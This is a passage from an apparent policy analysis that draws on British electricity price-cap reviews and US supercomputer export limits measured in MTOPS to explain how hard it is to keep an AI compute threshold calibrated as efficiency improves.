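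In February 1995 one of the companies, Northern Electric, promised its shareholders a package worth £560 million to fend off a takeover. According to Hansard (1995), the record of parliamentary debates, Littlechild decided on 6 March to review the caps. He announced this the next day, and shares in the distribution companies fell by 20 per cent. Shares in the two big generating companies, which the caps did not cover, fell by 10 per cent. The government had finished selling £4 billion of those shares the day before.

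The second review found no reason to change the estimate of how much more efficient the companies could become. Littlechild writes that he needed "some new justification" for a tighter cap, and he found it in an appeal by a Scottish company. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission, which decided the appeal, disallowed the cost of redundancies and rejected an adjustment to the value of the company's assets. Littlechild applied similar reasoning to the 12 English and Welsh companies, which let him raise X from 2 to 3 and make the further one-off cut. The reset therefore came from public anger and a change in accounting method.

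Later figures suggest that the efficiency estimate was still much too low. Littlechild, who had access to audited accounts, had assumed that the companies' controllable operating costs would fall by 3 per cent a year, or about 9 per cent over three years. Ofgem (1999), the energy regulator that succeeded his office, reported that distribution operating costs had fallen by about a quarter in real terms between 1994/95 and 1997/98. The two cost measures differ somewhat, and the tighter caps may have pushed companies to save more. But the next control, in 2000, also began with a large one-off cut, averaging 15.5 per cent by Littlechild's figures.

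Customers paid for the first error, and neither review refunded them for the years before 1995. They did gain from the later cuts. According to Ofgem (1998), average distribution charges had fallen by about 25 per cent in real terms since 1994/95. Shareholders who had bought just before March 1995 lost money when the regulator reopened a settlement that every company had accepted.

### American limits on computer exports

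The United States required a licence to export fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, because such machines help design weapons. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, a fixed limit would have covered more and more of the machines on sale worldwide. Presidents therefore kept raising the limit, whereas a compute threshold meant to hold capability constant has to fall.

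These are the limits given in two reports by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which is now called the Government Accountability Office.

| Date | Speed above which exports to these countries needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
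| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit almost a thousandfold in eight years. That averages a factor of about 2.4 a year, similar to the lower estimates of AI efficiency gains. But the increases were uneven. The civilian limit rose fourfold between January 1996 and August 2000, then nearly sevenfold in the next 17 months.

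Exporters could use the higher licensing limit announced in August 2000 immediately. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that for computers somewhat below the limit, a company had to notify the Commerce Department before each sale. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to object, and any objection meant that the sale needed a licence. The threshold for this notice rose from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS only in February 2001, so for six months companies still had to notify the government of sales that no longer automatically needed a licence.

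A law passed in 1997 required the President to justify each change to Congress. Each justification had to address whether other countries sold comparable computers, all the military uses of these computers and the effect on national security. GAO repeatedly found fault with the justifications. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) concluded that the President's report had overstated the foreign supply. The President's August 2000 report discussed 22 military applications, although a study for the government had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the next increase was also inadequately justified.

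The 2002 increase depended on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Manufacturers had told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers early that year, and such a machine would run at close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the President's report and found that only one was making the server by May. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make it, because there was little software or demand for it. The Commerce Department had not checked the forecast independently, and senior officials said it lacked the resources to do so.

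GAO published this finding in August 2002, seven months after the President announced the new limit, and asked Congress to consider requiring a full assessment before any further change. Regular outside review kept finding the same weakness for years but did not correct it. In 2006, after the government had replaced MTOPS with another unit, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* found that the justification still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

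The Commerce Department said that its review had been thorough. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but argued that the limit no longer mattered much, because buyers could link slower computers into a cluster. GAO had called the controls ineffective in 2000 for this reason, noting that clusters of freely available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. In 2002 it put more weight on how hard such clusters were to operate. A higher limit would help foreign weapons programmes less if they could already build clusters that did the same work.

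The forecast misjudged how soon fast machines would be widely available, which created a risk to national security. The size of that risk is unknown, partly because American officials in China still had more than 700 checks on exported computers to carry out. Manufacturers probably gained little. In 2001 they applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved all but one.

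A deeper problem, which GAO reported to Congress in May 2000, was that the government had not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. Without a defined capability that the limit was meant to prevent, officials could not tell whether it had become too high or too low, so they followed the market.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A regulator can only infer algorithmic efficiency from the performance of released models, whereas buyers know what they paid for a solar power system and engineers can calculate a computer's speed from its design. But even for computers, a group of officials, manufacturers and academics found in December 1997 that real performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of 2. The disagreement about AI is much larger, since schedules based on the lowest and highest central estimates would be 24 times apart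 after one year.

The British case is the closest match, because the regulator had to estimate an efficiency gain that had not yet happened. One consultant told Littlechild that neither the regulators nor the companies knew what efficient costs were. Even so, audited accounts showed each year what the companies had spent, whereas a compute threshold produces no such records for the models below it.

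The errors in these cases were also much smaller than those a compute threshold could build up. The German tariff would have been about 1.25 times what it should have been after two years, and British charges were about 1.15 times what they should have been after five. Both caused public disputes and repeated resets. In the main example for AI, the threshold is off by a factor of 7.6 after five years.

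People noticed the German and British errors because they had visible effects, such as a rush to install panels or a jump in profits. Those signals were noisy, and the rise in British share prices was partly a reaction to a leak. A compute threshold that is too low would probably draw complaints from the developers it burdens. One that is too high might go unnoticed, because developers who escape the rule have no reason to mention it. A regulator could count the models that cross the threshold, much as Germany counted gigawatts, but that number also grows when companies spend more on training.

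In 1997 a new British government imposed a windfall tax on the privatised utilities, which took back some of the profits that the early price caps had allowed. No later measure can restore control over a dangerous model once its parameters are public.

Littlechild left a faulty cap in place mainly so that companies would keep looking for savings, which customers would eventually share. That reason doesn't apply to an AI compute threshold, which isn't meant to reward developers for using less computation, so an early reset wouldn't defeat its purpose. Developers would still need notice, but only a few months, whereas the British companies had been promised five years.
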